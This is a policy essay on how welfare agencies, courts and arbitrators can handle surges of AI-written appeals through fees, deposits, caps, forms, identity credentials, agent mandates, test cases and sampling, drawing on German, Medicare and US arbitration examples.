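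Defenders of human review reply that a person can notice facts outside the record and take responsibility for the result. *Better together* links human oversight to accountability, empathy and the prevention of bias. Day's correction of the newborn's file is a good example of what a person can notice. A reviewer might also realise that an appellant missed a deadline because they were in hospital, and call the hospital to confirm.

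This reply is weaker if the case only requires applying a clear rule to agreed facts. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 a fictional car accident dispute that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. The experiment varied where the accident happened, which side seemed more sympathetic, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 made no legal errors, significantly fewer than the judges. *Judge AI* (2026) reports a similar result for another set of cases but leaves open whether following the law more strictly makes the LLM a better judge. The LLM's decisions resembled those of students, whom few people would consider ready to be judges.

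A human reviewer therefore adds most when the facts are incomplete or the rule fits the case badly. But the reviewer needs a way to learn more, such as calling the clinic or talking to the appellant. Someone who quickly reads the same file as the software is unlikely to notice anything new. The argument from responsibility has a similar limit, since a doctor who signs tens of thousands of refusals a month can't meaningfully answer for any one of them. Green's objection is much stronger against rules that require only a person's involvement than against rules that specify what the person must be able to do.

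### Designing an independent review

An agency can have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The agency also gets a record of how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's answer, and in which direction. But reviewers have to work through the whole file themselves, so the agency loses much of the time AI could have saved.

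A cheaper change is to show reviewers the appellant's case first. *Man and machine* (2026) lists experiments in which judges showed anchoring, where an early piece of information pulls later judgments towards it, and confirmation bias, where people favour evidence for what they already believe. A reviewer who sees "refused" at the top of a file may be prone to both. Putting the appellant's account first could bias the reviewer towards the appellant instead, and none of the experiments described here tested this change. An agency could test it by randomly varying the order and comparing reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers.

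The reviewer could also get an argument against the AI's decision, written by another AI. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two LLMs argue for different answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. This design could particularly help appellants who write only a few plain lines, because an AI would search the file for the points they missed. But the questions in the experiment had a correct answer in the text, and many appeals have no such answer. The two sides would also need equally capable models, since the LLM judges in Suttle and Lillis's study tended to side with the stronger advocate.

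A minimum review time would rule out the kind of sign-off alleged at Cigna, but a reviewer could still open a file and wait without reading it. Time does seem to help when reviewers also know what to look for. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the Los Angeles court rejected none on the grounds that Worledge and colleagues audited, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The unaided students, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes, caught eight of the 11 such defects they faced.

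Minimum review times also require more staff hours. The invented agency has 4,000 staff hours a month for its 9,880 appeals, or about 24 minutes each. With a 30-minute minimum, it could decide at most 8,000 a month, and its backlog would grow by 1,880. Mello and colleagues suggest freeing some of those hours by letting AI approve requests that clearly meet the rules and keeping thorough human reviews for possible refusals. They accept that this would save less time than automating both approvals and refusals. Wrongful approvals would also get less scrutiny, but they do not leave a patient without care.

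## How can a channel limit volume without shutting out good cases?

An agency that cannot find enough reviewers can try to reduce the number of appeals, and Germany is debating whether to do this by charging claimants. At their November 2026 meeting in Hamburg, the state justice ministers called for measures against the AI-generated emergency applications that are blocking the social courts. According to the newspaper taz, these could include a "Schutzgebühr", a charge meant to discourage careless filing. Schebitz (2026), in *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, describes it as a contribution by claimants to the cost. The ministers' resolutions are not binding, but they often guide the federal justice ministry. *Hubig will Prozessrecht wegen KI-Klagenflut reformieren* (2026) had already reported in August that the federal minister, Stefanie Hubig, wanted to reform court procedure because of AI.

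Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, is considering a fee for lawsuits too. She says the state's social courts are overloaded, and Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions statements of claim up to 300 pages long.

German social courts seldom charge claimants, because many of them are poor. The harm a fee could do is clearest in emergency applications, where the applicant often says that they have no money for rent or food. If a court waited for payment before reading such an application, it would in effect be refusing it.

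The welfare groups that published the 2026 caseload figures want independent advice for claimants outside the Jobcenters, and they warn that existing advice services are short of money and staff. Sell quotes Harald Thomé of Tacheles, who says that people need support in using their rights as well as the formal possibility of going to court. The groups said this in October, before the ministers met, so they were not responding to the fee proposal. About a third of the suits completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, and a flat fee would have charged those claimants for getting an official decision put right.

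A fee is only one of the available limits, and all of them put off some people with good cases.

| Limit | What it stops | What it misses | Whom it deters most | Will better AI defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Appeals with low odds or low stakes | Long filings | People short of money | No |
| Refundable deposit | Appeals with low odds | Long filings | People who cannot pay in advance | No |
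| Cap per person | Serial filing | Long filings, and many people filing once | People with recurring disputes | Only with other people's identities |
| Page limit | Long arguments | High numbers | People with complicated cases | No, AI makes it easier to comply |
| Structured form | Missing facts, wrong procedure | False answers | People whose case doesn't fit the form | Partly, since AI can invent answers |
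| Identity check | Fake and duplicate appellants | Real people with weak cases | People without documents | Partly, through forgery |
| In-person step | Fully automated filing | Determined people with weak cases | Disabled people, carers, people far away | Not soon |
| Penalty for abuse | Repeated hopeless filings | First-time filers | Cautious people with good cases | Partly, by rewording repeats |
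| Ban on AI-written text | Text that a detector recognises | AI text that someone has reworded | People who need help with writing | Yes |

### Fees and refundable deposits

In the model from earlier, a person appeals when pB > c. A fee F simply adds to the cost, so the condition becomes pB > c + F. A deposit D that the agency returns to everyone who wins costs the appellant money only if they lose, which happens with probability 1 − p:

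pB > c + (1 − p)D

A $100 deposit therefore costs an average of $40 for someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning and $95 for someone with a 5 per cent chance. Rearranging the formula shows that an appeal is worth filing only if the chance of winning is at least (c + D)/(B + D).

The invented agency can decide 4,000 appeals a month but receives 9,880 once LLMs have cut the cost of appealing to $2. To get down to 4,000, it has to deter everyone with less than a 20 per cent chance of winning the $500. A fee of $98 or a deposit of $122.50 would do this.

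| Each month, with drafting at $2 | No charge | $98 fee | $122.50 deposit | Same deposit, but half of the wronged people cannot pay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals filed | 9,880 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Deserved appeals filed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrongful refusals reversed | about 240 | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Average charge to a wronged appellant | $0 | $98 | $49 | $49 |

If everyone can pay, either charge clears the backlog and lets reviewers correct more than twice as many wrongful refusals. The deposit is fairer because it costs wronged people half as much on average, and those who win get it all back. But reviewers make mistakes, so 400 of the 1,000 wronged people who appeal would still lose both the appeal and the deposit.

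The last column shows the main weakness, which is that the formula compares average gains and losses but doesn't account for whether someone has $122.50 today. If half of the wronged people don't, deserved appeals fall back to 500 out of 3,500, the same as before LLMs. The deposit would then block deserved appeals as paperwork once did. A fee would have the same effect. A long queue makes a deposit worse because the agency holds the money until it decides.

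The usual answer is to exempt poor people from the deposit. That could work for an insurer or a platform, where most users can afford one. At a welfare agency, nearly every appellant would be exempt, so the deposit would deter almost nobody. The agency could instead collect the money afterward, and only from people who lose. The formula would stay the same and nobody would have to pay in advance, but the fear of a debt may still put off people with good cases, and an agency can hardly take much from someone living on basic support. Whichever version it uses, the agency should not keep the money, because it would then profit from rejecting appeals.

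Fees deter less when more is at stake. The $405 fee for a US federal lawsuit did not prevent the surge in filings by self-represented plaintiffs who had to pay it.

Governments like fees because they can introduce them quickly wherever they already take payments. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid charging people to apply for welfare, and that it is often unclear where raising fees is lawful. Their main example of a fee comes from Australia, where the government has considered bringing back charges for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. People sometimes need such a request to get the file that shows why an agency refused them, so charging for requests would make some appeals more expensive even if the appeal itself stayed free. Exempting requests for one's own records would avoid most of that harm.

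### Charging people who file again and again

Before LLMs, the German state of Hesse proposed a fee for frequent litigants only. Mülder (2021), in *Eine Gebühr für Stammgäste?*, describes a bill that would have charged people €30 for each social court case, starting with their tenth in ten years. The court would not have acted on the case until the person paid, and would have treated it as withdrawn after three months without payment. Legal aid would not have covered the fee.

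Hesse had some evidence of a problem. About a fifth of the cases that reached its higher social court between 2010 and 2019 (5,843 of 29,718) came from 140 people, and one person brought 250 in 2019 alone. But Mülder points out that there were no comparable figures for Hesse's lower social courts, and that a 2009 study found people overestimated how much of the growth in suits was due to free access.

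Some honest claimants could also reach nine cases in ten years. Someone whose health insurer keeps refusing the same recurring treatment could get there quickly, as could someone who has lived on benefits for a decade and disputes one decision a year. The original bill counted even cases that the claimant had won. A committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, recommended counting only cases the claimant had lost entirely, but the Bundesrat rejected the bill in March 2021. Mülder adds that frequent litigants would probably have contested the fee itself, giving the judges another dispute to decide.

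A fee like Hesse's would do little about the present surge if most of the growth comes from new litigants, as it did in the American surge. Such a fee makes more sense as a response to a few people who use LLMs to keep a dispute going.

*Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!* (Reeßing, 2026) sets out a narrower proposal from the family law group of a German judges' association. The group wants family courts to be able to require payment in advance for applications that merely repeat ones the court has already dealt with properly, and when a party insists on a particular way of taking evidence that the court thinks unnecessary. The judges describe people who file complaint after complaint and ask for their judge's removal, then object just as quickly to whoever has to decide that request. Hearings fall through as a result.

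This proposal is much easier to defend than a general fee, because a person's first application stays free of the new charge. It concerns family courts, and nobody has tested it in welfare disputes. Its weakness is that repeat applications can be hard to identify. An LLM can rewrite an application in a minute so that hardly a sentence matches the old one. The court would have to compare the facts and requests in the two versions, which takes some of the time the payment was supposed to save.

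Under German welfare law, claimants can also ask the authority to review a decision even after a court has upheld it, then challenge the result and start again. In November 2025 the Justizministerkonferenz (2025), the conference of state justice ministers, asked the federal government to consider requiring reasons for such requests, setting a time limit, or excluding requests once a court has ruled. Requiring reasons would have saved some work ten years ago, but claimants can now get them from an LLM for free. Excluding requests after a court ruling would work, but it would shut out anyone who later finds the document that proves their case. Mülder suggests that judges could instead review a repeated challenge only briefly unless it contains something new.

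German social courts can already penalise abuse. The presiding judge must first explain why continuing the case is abusive and warn the person that they may have to pay. If they carry on, the court can charge them for the expense they cause. Mülder prefers this to an entry fee because a judge looks at the case before anyone pays, although the conditions are so strict that the penalty may have little effect. The procedure also takes up a judge's time, and it can't be used against someone who brings one weak but sincere appeal. Such people probably account for more of the extra volume than serial litigants do.

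### Limits on number and length

None of these charges depends on how much a person sends. *Kläger flutete Sozialgericht mit über 180.000 Seiten* (Brock, 2026) reports on a claimant who sent a German social court more than 180,000 pages. Reading them at a minute a page would take 3,000 hours. A channel that faces both long cases and large numbers of short ones needs a page limit as well as a cap on cases, because the cap doesn't limit the length of each case and a page limit doesn't help when 10,000 people each send one page.

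Better AI makes a page limit easier to comply with, which is an unusual advantage. An LLM can cut ninety pages of argument to five, and the appellant can check whether the short version still tells their story. Cutting is harder for the court. Reeßing notes that judges would have to check any software that made AI-written filings readable again, which would use up much of the benefit. The constitutional right to be heard also requires German judges to take note of what the parties submit, so a firm limit in Germany would probably need legislation.

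The length limit should apply to argument but not to evidence, because a person with a long illness has a long medical file. People with complicated cases should be able to ask for more space. If an appeal is too long, the agency should ask for a shorter version instead of rejecting it, because rejection would punish people for not knowing the rule. The delay should not count against the appellant. The same limit should apply to the organisation on the other side, since lawyers also write too much. According to the Bayerische Staatszeitung, the Munich lawyer Holger Weimann says that courts now receive filings of hundreds of pages in simple civil cases.

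Caps on the number of filings are easy to get wrong when the agency doesn't know who is filing. In Japan, the authorities responded to a flood of comments in a public consultation by blocking certain IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. People can get round such a block by switching connections, and a cap on each address may force everyone who uses the same library computer to share one allowance.

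### Forms and appointments

*KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement by the social law group of the judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung, describes mistakes that none of these limits would fix. Chatbots tell people to ask a court for an emergency order before applying to the Jobcenter for the benefit. They leave out that a person must register as unemployed before unemployment benefit can begin. Claimants who leave everything to the chatbot overlook the court's requests for documents. These people may be entitled to the money, but applying to the court is the wrong first step.

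The group suggests an online service that guides people through filing, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. A form could ask when the person applied to the Jobcenter, what it replied and when their money will run out. Someone who has not applied yet would learn before filing that they need to, and could apply the same day. Such a form reduces hopeless filings and, unlike a fee, also helps the people who would have made them.

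A form is useful for the facts it collects, so it doesn't matter much if an LLM fills it in. An LLM may invent answers, but some can be checked automatically. South Korea, for example, introduced a service for verifying case numbers after AI-written filings increased in its civil courts. Forms also need a free-text box with a length limit, for arguments their designers didn't anticipate, and people who can't use a website need to be able to give the same answers by phone or on paper.

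Requiring people to appear in person would stop software from filing appeals on its own. It would also bring back the burden of the Social Security office closures, which deterred eligible people more than others. An interview is useful when the appellant wants one or when the reviewer needs to hear an account that no document can confirm. Making everyone travel to an office just to submit an appeal serves neither purpose.

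### One appeal per person and decision

A cap is simple to enforce for most benefit and insurance appeals, because the agency or insurer addresses each refusal to a named person and gives it a reference number. Its software can accept one appeal per number and add later letters to the same file, so sending more letters doesn't create more appeals.

Identity checks stop duplicates and appeals from people who do not exist. They would not remove any of the invented agency's 9,880 appeals, because each comes from a different person about a different refusal. Schmitz and colleagues recommend identity checks for the most exposed services, partly because an agency that knows who is writing can fill in what it already has on file. More than 100 jurisdictions have some digital identity system, though the quality varies widely.

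Volume is harder to limit on online platforms, because one person can open a thousand accounts and a user suspended from complaining can come back under another name. Asking everyone for a passport would solve this but would also reveal their identity to the platform, which is dangerous for a dissident or someone hiding from a violent partner. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which let people prove that they are real and distinct individuals without revealing who they are.

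In one design, an issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it, then issues one tied to a secret number on the person's phone. When the person complains about a decision, the platform sends the phone a label for that decision. The phone combines the label with the secret number to produce a code, along with a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to some valid credential. The same person and label always produce the same code, so the platform can spot a second complaint about the same decision. A different label produces a code that the platform can't connect with the first.

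That privacy makes it harder to penalise abuse. To suspend someone for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints, the platform has to know that the complaints come from the same person. It could give each person one label for all their complaints over six months, but it could then link those complaints to each other. A shorter period would protect privacy better but make repeated abuse harder to detect.

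A credential proves that a person exists, but not that they are the one using it. People can rent theirs out. If renting one cost $5, a campaign could file 10,000 complaints for $50,000, which would stop a prankster but not a government. Theft harms the owner more than renting does, because the thief may use up their only appeal. Owners need a quick way to cancel a stolen credential, and the agency should let them replace an appeal they did not make. If several bodies issue credentials, one person may also be able to collect one from each.

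Requiring proof of identity before an appeal could do the most harm to people without documents, including refugees, people who lost their papers while homeless, and people refused a benefit because the agency doubted who they were. People in the last group could not dispute the agency's reason for refusing them. An agency can avoid this by accepting the appeal first and checking identity before it pays any money or shows anyone the file.

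### When an AI agent or a company files the appeal

An AI agent can watch for a refusal, collect the documents and submit the appeal before the deadline. Agencies could try to keep such agents off their websites, but the usual tests for telling people from software, such as picking out pictures of traffic lights, no longer work reliably. Blocking agents would also hurt people who rely on one because they cannot use the website on their own.

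A better approach is for the agent to show whose appeal it is filing. The appellant could use a digital identity to sign a short mandate that names the decision, says what the agent may do, and expires on a set date. The agency would count the appeal against that person's allowance, so one agent could act for 10,000 people without looking like an attacker. The mandate should state separately whether the agent may see the file or withdraw the appeal, since a mistake about either could expose the person's private information or lose them their claim.

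Requiring a separate mandate for each decision also prevents a standing instruction to appeal everything. The person would have to look at the refusal and confirm the facts, which takes a minute or two and makes clear who is responsible for them. Many people will confirm without reading. Some people cannot do this themselves, so a relative or adviser should be able to sign for them, as they can on paper.

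Companies that appeal for a share of the proceeds earn more by filing more appeals. Dutch municipalities received many objections to property valuations from such companies. Schmitz and colleagues report that the Netherlands responded with a narrow reform that stopped the companies from collecting fees on certain types of request. Homeowners can still object, but the companies no longer have a reason to object in bulk. The reform hurts homeowners who would never have objected without a company to do the work.

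Germany's justice ministers have suggested a milder version for mass litigation in the civil courts. In June 2026 the Justizministerkonferenz (2026) asked for a bill to cut lawyers' fees in such cases because the documents now take much less work to produce. Both measures rely on cutting an intermediary's fee, so they stop working once a homeowner's own AI agent can object for about 12p, as in the British council tax example.

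### Banning AI-written appeals

Even if AI caused the surge, a rule that refuses AI-written appeals, or charges only for those, would be hard to enforce. To charge only for AI-written emergency applications, German courts would have to establish who or what wrote each one, and a claimant could avoid the charge by copying the text out by hand. AI-written text will also become harder to detect as LLMs write more like people.

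Even a perfect detector of AI use would not show which appeals are deserved. Suppose people use AI for 80 per cent of the invented agency's appeals, in good and bad cases alike, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those. A ban on AI use would throw out 720 of the 1,000 deserved appeals. The staff could easily decide the remaining 2,770 or so appeals, but only a tenth of them would be deserved, as before. Reviewers would correct 168 wrongful refusals a month, fewer than the 240 they correct with no limit at all.

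AI use and merit may be somewhat related, since the AI-like complaints in Cohen-Sasson's study failed somewhat more often than the others. But a court that refused to read AI-like complaints would also have turned away the 39 per cent of finished cases with such complaints that judges did not dismiss.

A ban on using AI to write appeals would most hurt people who write badly or in a second language. Both groups in the German judges' association accept that AI can help such people explain their situation, though they complain about its effect on the courts. People have also traditionally not had to write their own appeals. For example, the autumn issue of the Hessian judges' magazine, Richterbund Hessen's *Justiz im Wandel* (2026), which has AI-written lawsuits as its cover story, also promises civil servants a template for objecting to their pay.

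## Can thousands of appeals be decided fairly without a full review of each?

If thousands of civil servants use the same template to object to their pay, they all raise the same legal question, and a court needs to answer it only once. Appeals against automated decisions often share questions too, because a faulty program repeats its mistakes. An agency with too few reviewers can look for questions it can answer once for many appeals, instead of turning appellants away.

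An appeals body can sort appeals by urgency, so that someone about to lose their home doesn't wait behind a dispute over $20, and by complexity, so that easy cases get a shorter procedure. It can group appeals that raise the same issue and settle that issue for the whole group. If the issue is hard, it can decide a few test cases first (American lawyers call them bellwethers) while the other appellants wait. Or it can review a random sample and apply the sample's success rate to everyone. Grouping, test cases and sampling can save far more work than sorting, but they may decide one person's appeal based on somebody else's.

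### How Medicare cleared 800,000 appeals

The main precedent comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people. When Medicare refuses to pay a hospital, the hospital can appeal twice to contractors and then to an administrative law judge inside the federal health department, who is supposed to decide within 90 days. After that, it can appeal to a review council and then to the courts.

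The surge began with a change by the department itself. In 2010 it fully introduced a programme in which private auditors looked for improper payments and, as Congress required, were paid according to how much they recovered. GAO's *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that appeals to the judges rose from 41,733 in fiscal 2010 to 432,534 in fiscal 2014. According to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2016), the department also blamed growth in the number of patients, appeals by state agencies, and providers who challenged virtually every refusal.

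*American Hospital Association, et al v. Sylvia Burwell* (Tatel, 2016), an appeals court ruling, describes a backlog of more than 800,000 appeals in July 2014, before judges who could decide about 72,000 a year. Their office had stopped assigning new appeals to judges for at least two years. Decisions released in early 2015 had taken 572 days on average, and some appeals looked likely to take a decade. The department collected the disputed money before a judge had heard the case, which three hospital groups said made it hard to pay for improvements such as new intensive care beds. The government conceded that 43 per cent of appeals to the judges succeeded, so many appellants were owed the money.

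The American Hospital Association and the three groups had sued in May 2014. The trial court dismissed the case, but the appeals court revived it in February 2016, holding that the deadlines were mandatory. (A different appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, held in *Cumberland Cnty. Hosp. v. Burwell* (2016) that the law does not guarantee a hearing within 90 days.) The trial court then ordered the department to eliminate the backlog by the end of 2020. The appeals court threw out that order because the trial court had not established that the department could lawfully comply.

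Congress ended the stalemate in March 2018 by appropriating $182.3 million, which the department expected would more than double the number of appeals it could decide. In *American Hospital Association v. Azar* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia made the department's own forecast binding and ordered it to clear a backlog of 426,594 appeals by the end of fiscal 2022. The department narrowly missed that deadline. By 31 March 2023, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Status Report* (2023), only 663 appeals were late, and half of all pending appeals were less than 37 days old.

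Extra judges were only part of the solution. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare appeals backlog down more than 52% since 2015, HHS reports* shows that pending appeals fell from more than 886,000 to 417,198 by the end of fiscal 2018, when the new money had barely begun to take effect. One reason was a bulk settlement in 2014, when the department offered hospitals 68 per cent of the disputed amount for certain inpatient stays if they dropped their appeals. GAO estimates that this resolved about 243,000 appeals awaiting a judge, nearly a third of those pending. The settlement had cost about $1.3 billion by June 2015.

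The terms of the offer made it hard to game. A hospital had to settle all its eligible claims, so it couldn't take 68 per cent for the weak ones and keep fighting over the strong ones. Only stays that began before October 2013 qualified, so nobody could profit by filing new appeals. It is less clear whether 68 per cent was fair. In a survey by their own association, hospitals reported winning 66 per cent of completed appeals against the auditors, which would make the offer about fair. The government's figure of 43 per cent would make it generous, but that figure covers every kind of appeal the judges decided.

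The department also reduced the number of new disputes. It clarified when a short hospital stay counts as inpatient care, paused audits of such stays for more than two years, and later shortened how far back auditors could look. In the six months to March 2023, the judges' office received 20,885 appeals, almost exactly the same rate as in 2010. If appeals had kept arriving at the 2014 rate, even doubling the number of decisions a year would have resolved only a third of them.

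The final count may also have understated the remaining backlog. Of the 663 late appeals, 58 were "big box" appeals, each combining at least 30 claims and sometimes thousands. The hospitals objected that the department could not readily say how many claims most of the pending big-box appeals contained. An agency that groups appeals therefore has to report how many people or claims are waiting, as well as how many files.

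### When each claim costs the company a fee

American companies have faced a similar surge in private arbitration. Many require customers and workers to take disputes to an arbitrator individually and forbid them to sue as a group. The company usually pays most of the fees. This costs little when few people bring claims.

In 2019 lawyers filed arbitration claims for 6,250 couriers who said the delivery company DoorDash had wrongly classified them as contractors. *Alsup Order*, the federal court ruling that followed, gives the filing fees for each claim as $300 for the courier and $1,900 for the company. DoorDash therefore owed about $12 million before anyone had considered any of the claims, and it refused to pay. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate. As Quartz reported, he wrote that "DoorDash never expected that so many would actually seek arbitration", and called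 it hypocritical for the company to ask for a group lawsuit after denying workers that option.

A fee on the decision-maker gives it a reason to avoid wrongful refusals, but it also makes weak claims worth filing. If an insurer had to pay $1,900 whenever someone appealed over $500, it would save money by paying every appellant, whether or not their claim was valid. LLMs would make this worse by making claims easier to file.

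Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that defends companies, makes this complaint in the National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025). The American Arbitration Association (AAA), one of the two main providers of arbitration, received 92 mass filings in 2024, containing about 280,000 claims. Of the mass cases it closed that year, 59 per cent of consumer cases and 77 per cent of employment cases settled, while only 1 per cent and 2 per cent ended in an arbitrator's award. The firm takes this as evidence that fees force companies to settle. But companies also settle claims they expect to lose, and arbitrators decided too few claims for the figures to show how many had merit.

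The AAA and its main rival, JAMS, changed their rules and fee schedules in 2024, partly to reduce what mass filings cost businesses. A newer provider, New Era ADR, went further by offering subscriptions. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024) explains that a subscribing company pays a set amount for certain expenses however many people file. This removes the pressure to settle weak claims, but also a penalty for treating thousands of people badly.

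DoorDash switched to another provider. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Be Careful What You Wish For* notes that the company's lawyers had worked with that provider on its procedure for mass claims. Appellants have good reason to distrust a review procedure that the other side helped write.

Test cases are the other main response. Once enough people file similar claims, arbitrators decide a few, and both sides use the results to negotiate over the rest. American courts have accepted some versions and rejected others. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to enforce a Ticketmaster clause that sent customers to New Era for arbitration, because New Era's rules could bind people to rulings in test cases they had taken no part in. The Supreme Court left that decision in place in October 2025 (Mensch 2025, *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*). The Ninth Circuit distinguished New Era's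 rules from those of the arbitration providers AAA and JAMS (Cahoy 2024, *A Closer Look*).

Since then, courts have rejected challenges to how the AAA and JAMS coordinate mass claims, according to the American Bar Association's *Managing Mass Arbitration Risk* (2026). In one case, JAMS had combined more than 100,000 identical privacy claims into a single arbitration, and the Ninth Circuit refused to order separate ones.

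Waiting is the main disadvantage for people whose claims are not test cases. In 2025 a federal judge in California upheld a test-case clause, partly because the claimant could have left arbitration once a mass filing began. Another criticised a clause that did not let people leave the process if the test cases took unreasonably long.

An agency that uses test cases should therefore tell everyone in the group, let them add arguments or ask for their own hearing, and set a date after which they no longer have to wait. People who need money for rent should get it in the meantime. Each side should choose some of the test cases, and the rest should be drawn at random, because the agency could pick the weakest appeals and the appellants' lawyers would pick the strongest. Even then, a test case can settle whether a rule is lawful but not whether a particular person's account of their pain is true.

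### Sorting and drafting with AI

AI could do much of the work of finding urgent cases and cases that resemble each other. Governments introduced AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 suspected floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected, nearly always for a single step. Some countries already use AI to screen and sort incoming submissions, draft standard letters and handle routine cases alone.

German courts are also trying such tools. heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* describes Maki, a project in Lower Saxony that is meant to help courts with mass proceedings and the legal analysis of files. Hesse and Baden-Württemberg use a program called Jano, which went into regular use in the civil courts in December 2025, to remove names from judgments. The federal government says such anonymisation programs already outperform manual work on routine tasks. But anyone can check whether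 a name is still in a ruling, whereas deciding which of 5,000 lawsuits raise the same issue takes legal judgement. The article gives no accuracy figure for Maki. A human judge must still make every final decision.

General tests of AI agents are not much help here. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, reviewed 1,304 papers that present such tests, looking for realistic public-sector tasks that form part of a whole process, with results for cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No test met all these criteria, so an agency has to run its own.

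Overall accuracy can mislead here, as it can with human reviewers. If 500 of the invented agency's 9,880 monthly appeals are urgent, a program that labelled every appeal "not urgent" would be right about 95 per cent of the time. To find out what share of the urgent appeals the program catches, the agency needs people to read some of the appeals the program put at the back of the queue.

Appellants will also learn what the program looks for. If letters that mention eviction go to the front of the queue, people will tell each other, and chatbots may start adding a line about eviction to every appeal. Suppose the program used to send 600 appeals a month to the urgent queue and now sends 6,000. The agency can decide only 4,000 a month, so people who really are losing their homes will wait behind people who are not. Those facing eviction may do worst if they write their own letters and describe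 the problem in words the program doesn't recognise.

Sorting appeals by facts is much safer than sorting them by their wording, because a person can exploit the latter with an ordinary sentence, without hiding instructions to an AI reviewer. The agency knows when it stopped someone's payments and whether they have any other income on record, and the appellant can send a photograph of an eviction notice. Some people in danger will have no document to show, so they also need a way to reach a person who can move their case forward.

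Grouping appeals by wording has a similar weakness, because people who use the same chatbot may send nearly identical letters about different mistakes, and people with the same problem may describe it very differently. An agency should instead group appeals by what its own system did in each case, such as which rule led to the refusal and which data the system used.

RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* proposes software that sorts letters to members of the US Congress into clusters, so that 10,000 letters making the same point count as one view. A dispute over a go-kart track in Sydney brought the city council 3,682 submissions, which would have taken staff 45 days to read. Counting similar letters as one view makes sense for a consultation, where officials want to know what people think. If 10,000 appellants have the same complaint, the agency can consider the argument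 once, but it still owes each of them an answer and perhaps money.

AI drafting is most useful after a reviewer has decided the common issue. An LLM can then write each person a letter with their own dates and amounts, and ordinary software can check the dates and amounts against the file. If an LLM drafts the decision itself, the draft can influence the reviewer who is supposed to check it.

### What a sample can settle

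Suppose an agency has 5,000 similar appeals over $500 each. Reviewers pick 200 at random, examine them fully and find that 120 should succeed, which is 60 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. The true success rate for all 5,000 is therefore probably between 53 and 67 per cent. The agency gives the 200 people the results of their own reviews and pays each of the other 4,800 people 60 per cent of $500, or $300.

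| The other 4,800 appellants, if the estimate is exact | Number | Should get | Get | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 2,880 | $500 | $300 | $576,000 too little |
| Rightly refused | 1,920 | $0 | $300 | $576,000 too much |

The agency pays out $1.44 million, which is what it owes, give or take about $160,000. But it pays all 4,800 people the wrong amount. Each person it wrongly refused receives $200 too little, and that money in effect goes to people who were entitled to nothing.

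If a single hospital had filed all 4,800 appeals, it would lose on some claims, gain on others and end up with roughly the right sum. Medicare began a sampling trial in 2014 for appellants of this kind, who needed at least 250 disputed claims to take part. A judge would decide a random sample of one appellant's claims and apply the result to the rest. GAO notes that claims for which the patient would have to pay were not eligible. By August 2015, only one appellant had signed up, with 405 appeals.

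Sampling can also create disputes. Medicare also uses it against providers, by finding overpayments in a sample of claims and demanding a proportionate amount for the rest. HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general, found that in fiscal 2017 and 2018 reviewers overturned at least $42 million of these demands in cases involving a statistical test that Medicare may never have meant them to use.

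Making the $300 a voluntary offer would be fairer, but the agency would end up paying mostly weak claims. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of winning $500 should take the offer, while someone with a 90 per cent chance should refuse it and wait for a full review, unless they need the money this week. The agency would therefore also pay some strong claims from people too poor to wait.

Sometimes it is better to pay everyone in full. Let p be the share of the group that the agency wrongly refused, B the amount at stake and k the cost of a full review. Reversing every refusal costs less than reviewing each one if

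(1 − p)B < k

With $500 at stake in each appeal and reviews that cost $150, paying everyone is cheaper than reviewing each case when more than 70 per cent of the refusals were wrong. At 60 per cent, it would waste an average of $200 per appeal to save $150. The threshold is lower if waiting does people serious harm. As with the hospital settlement, the offer should cover only refusals made before a fixed date, or it will attract new appeals from people with no case.

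### Correcting the error for everyone

A sample is most useful for showing why the refusals were wrong. Suppose the agency's software treated a one-off back payment as regular monthly income in 125 of the 200 cases. Reviewers find that 119 of those people should have received the benefit, while the other six were ineligible anyway because they had too much in savings. Among the remaining 75 cases, they find one wrongful refusal, which had a different cause.

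The agency can now remove the back payment from everyone's income and rerun the other rules. About 2,975 of the 5,000 people would get the full $500, and those with too much in savings would still get nothing. Reviewers would still have to find roughly 25 wrongful refusals individually, but that is far better than paying 4,800 people the wrong amount. This approach works only if the stored record shows which payments were one-off and the other rules are sound.

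Medicare long lacked a good way to decide related appeals together, even for a single patient. Someone who rents oxygen equipment generates a claim every month. If Medicare refused the first claim, it refused the later ones too, so a year's supply could lead to 12 appeals. Winning the first generally did not settle the other 11, which had to go through the process separately. One contractor applied a successful appeal to related ones it was still handling, but it couldn't do this for appeals at higher levels. GAO recommended a more efficient method. It also found that the department's systems did not record why judges reversed refusals, which made recurring errors harder to spot.

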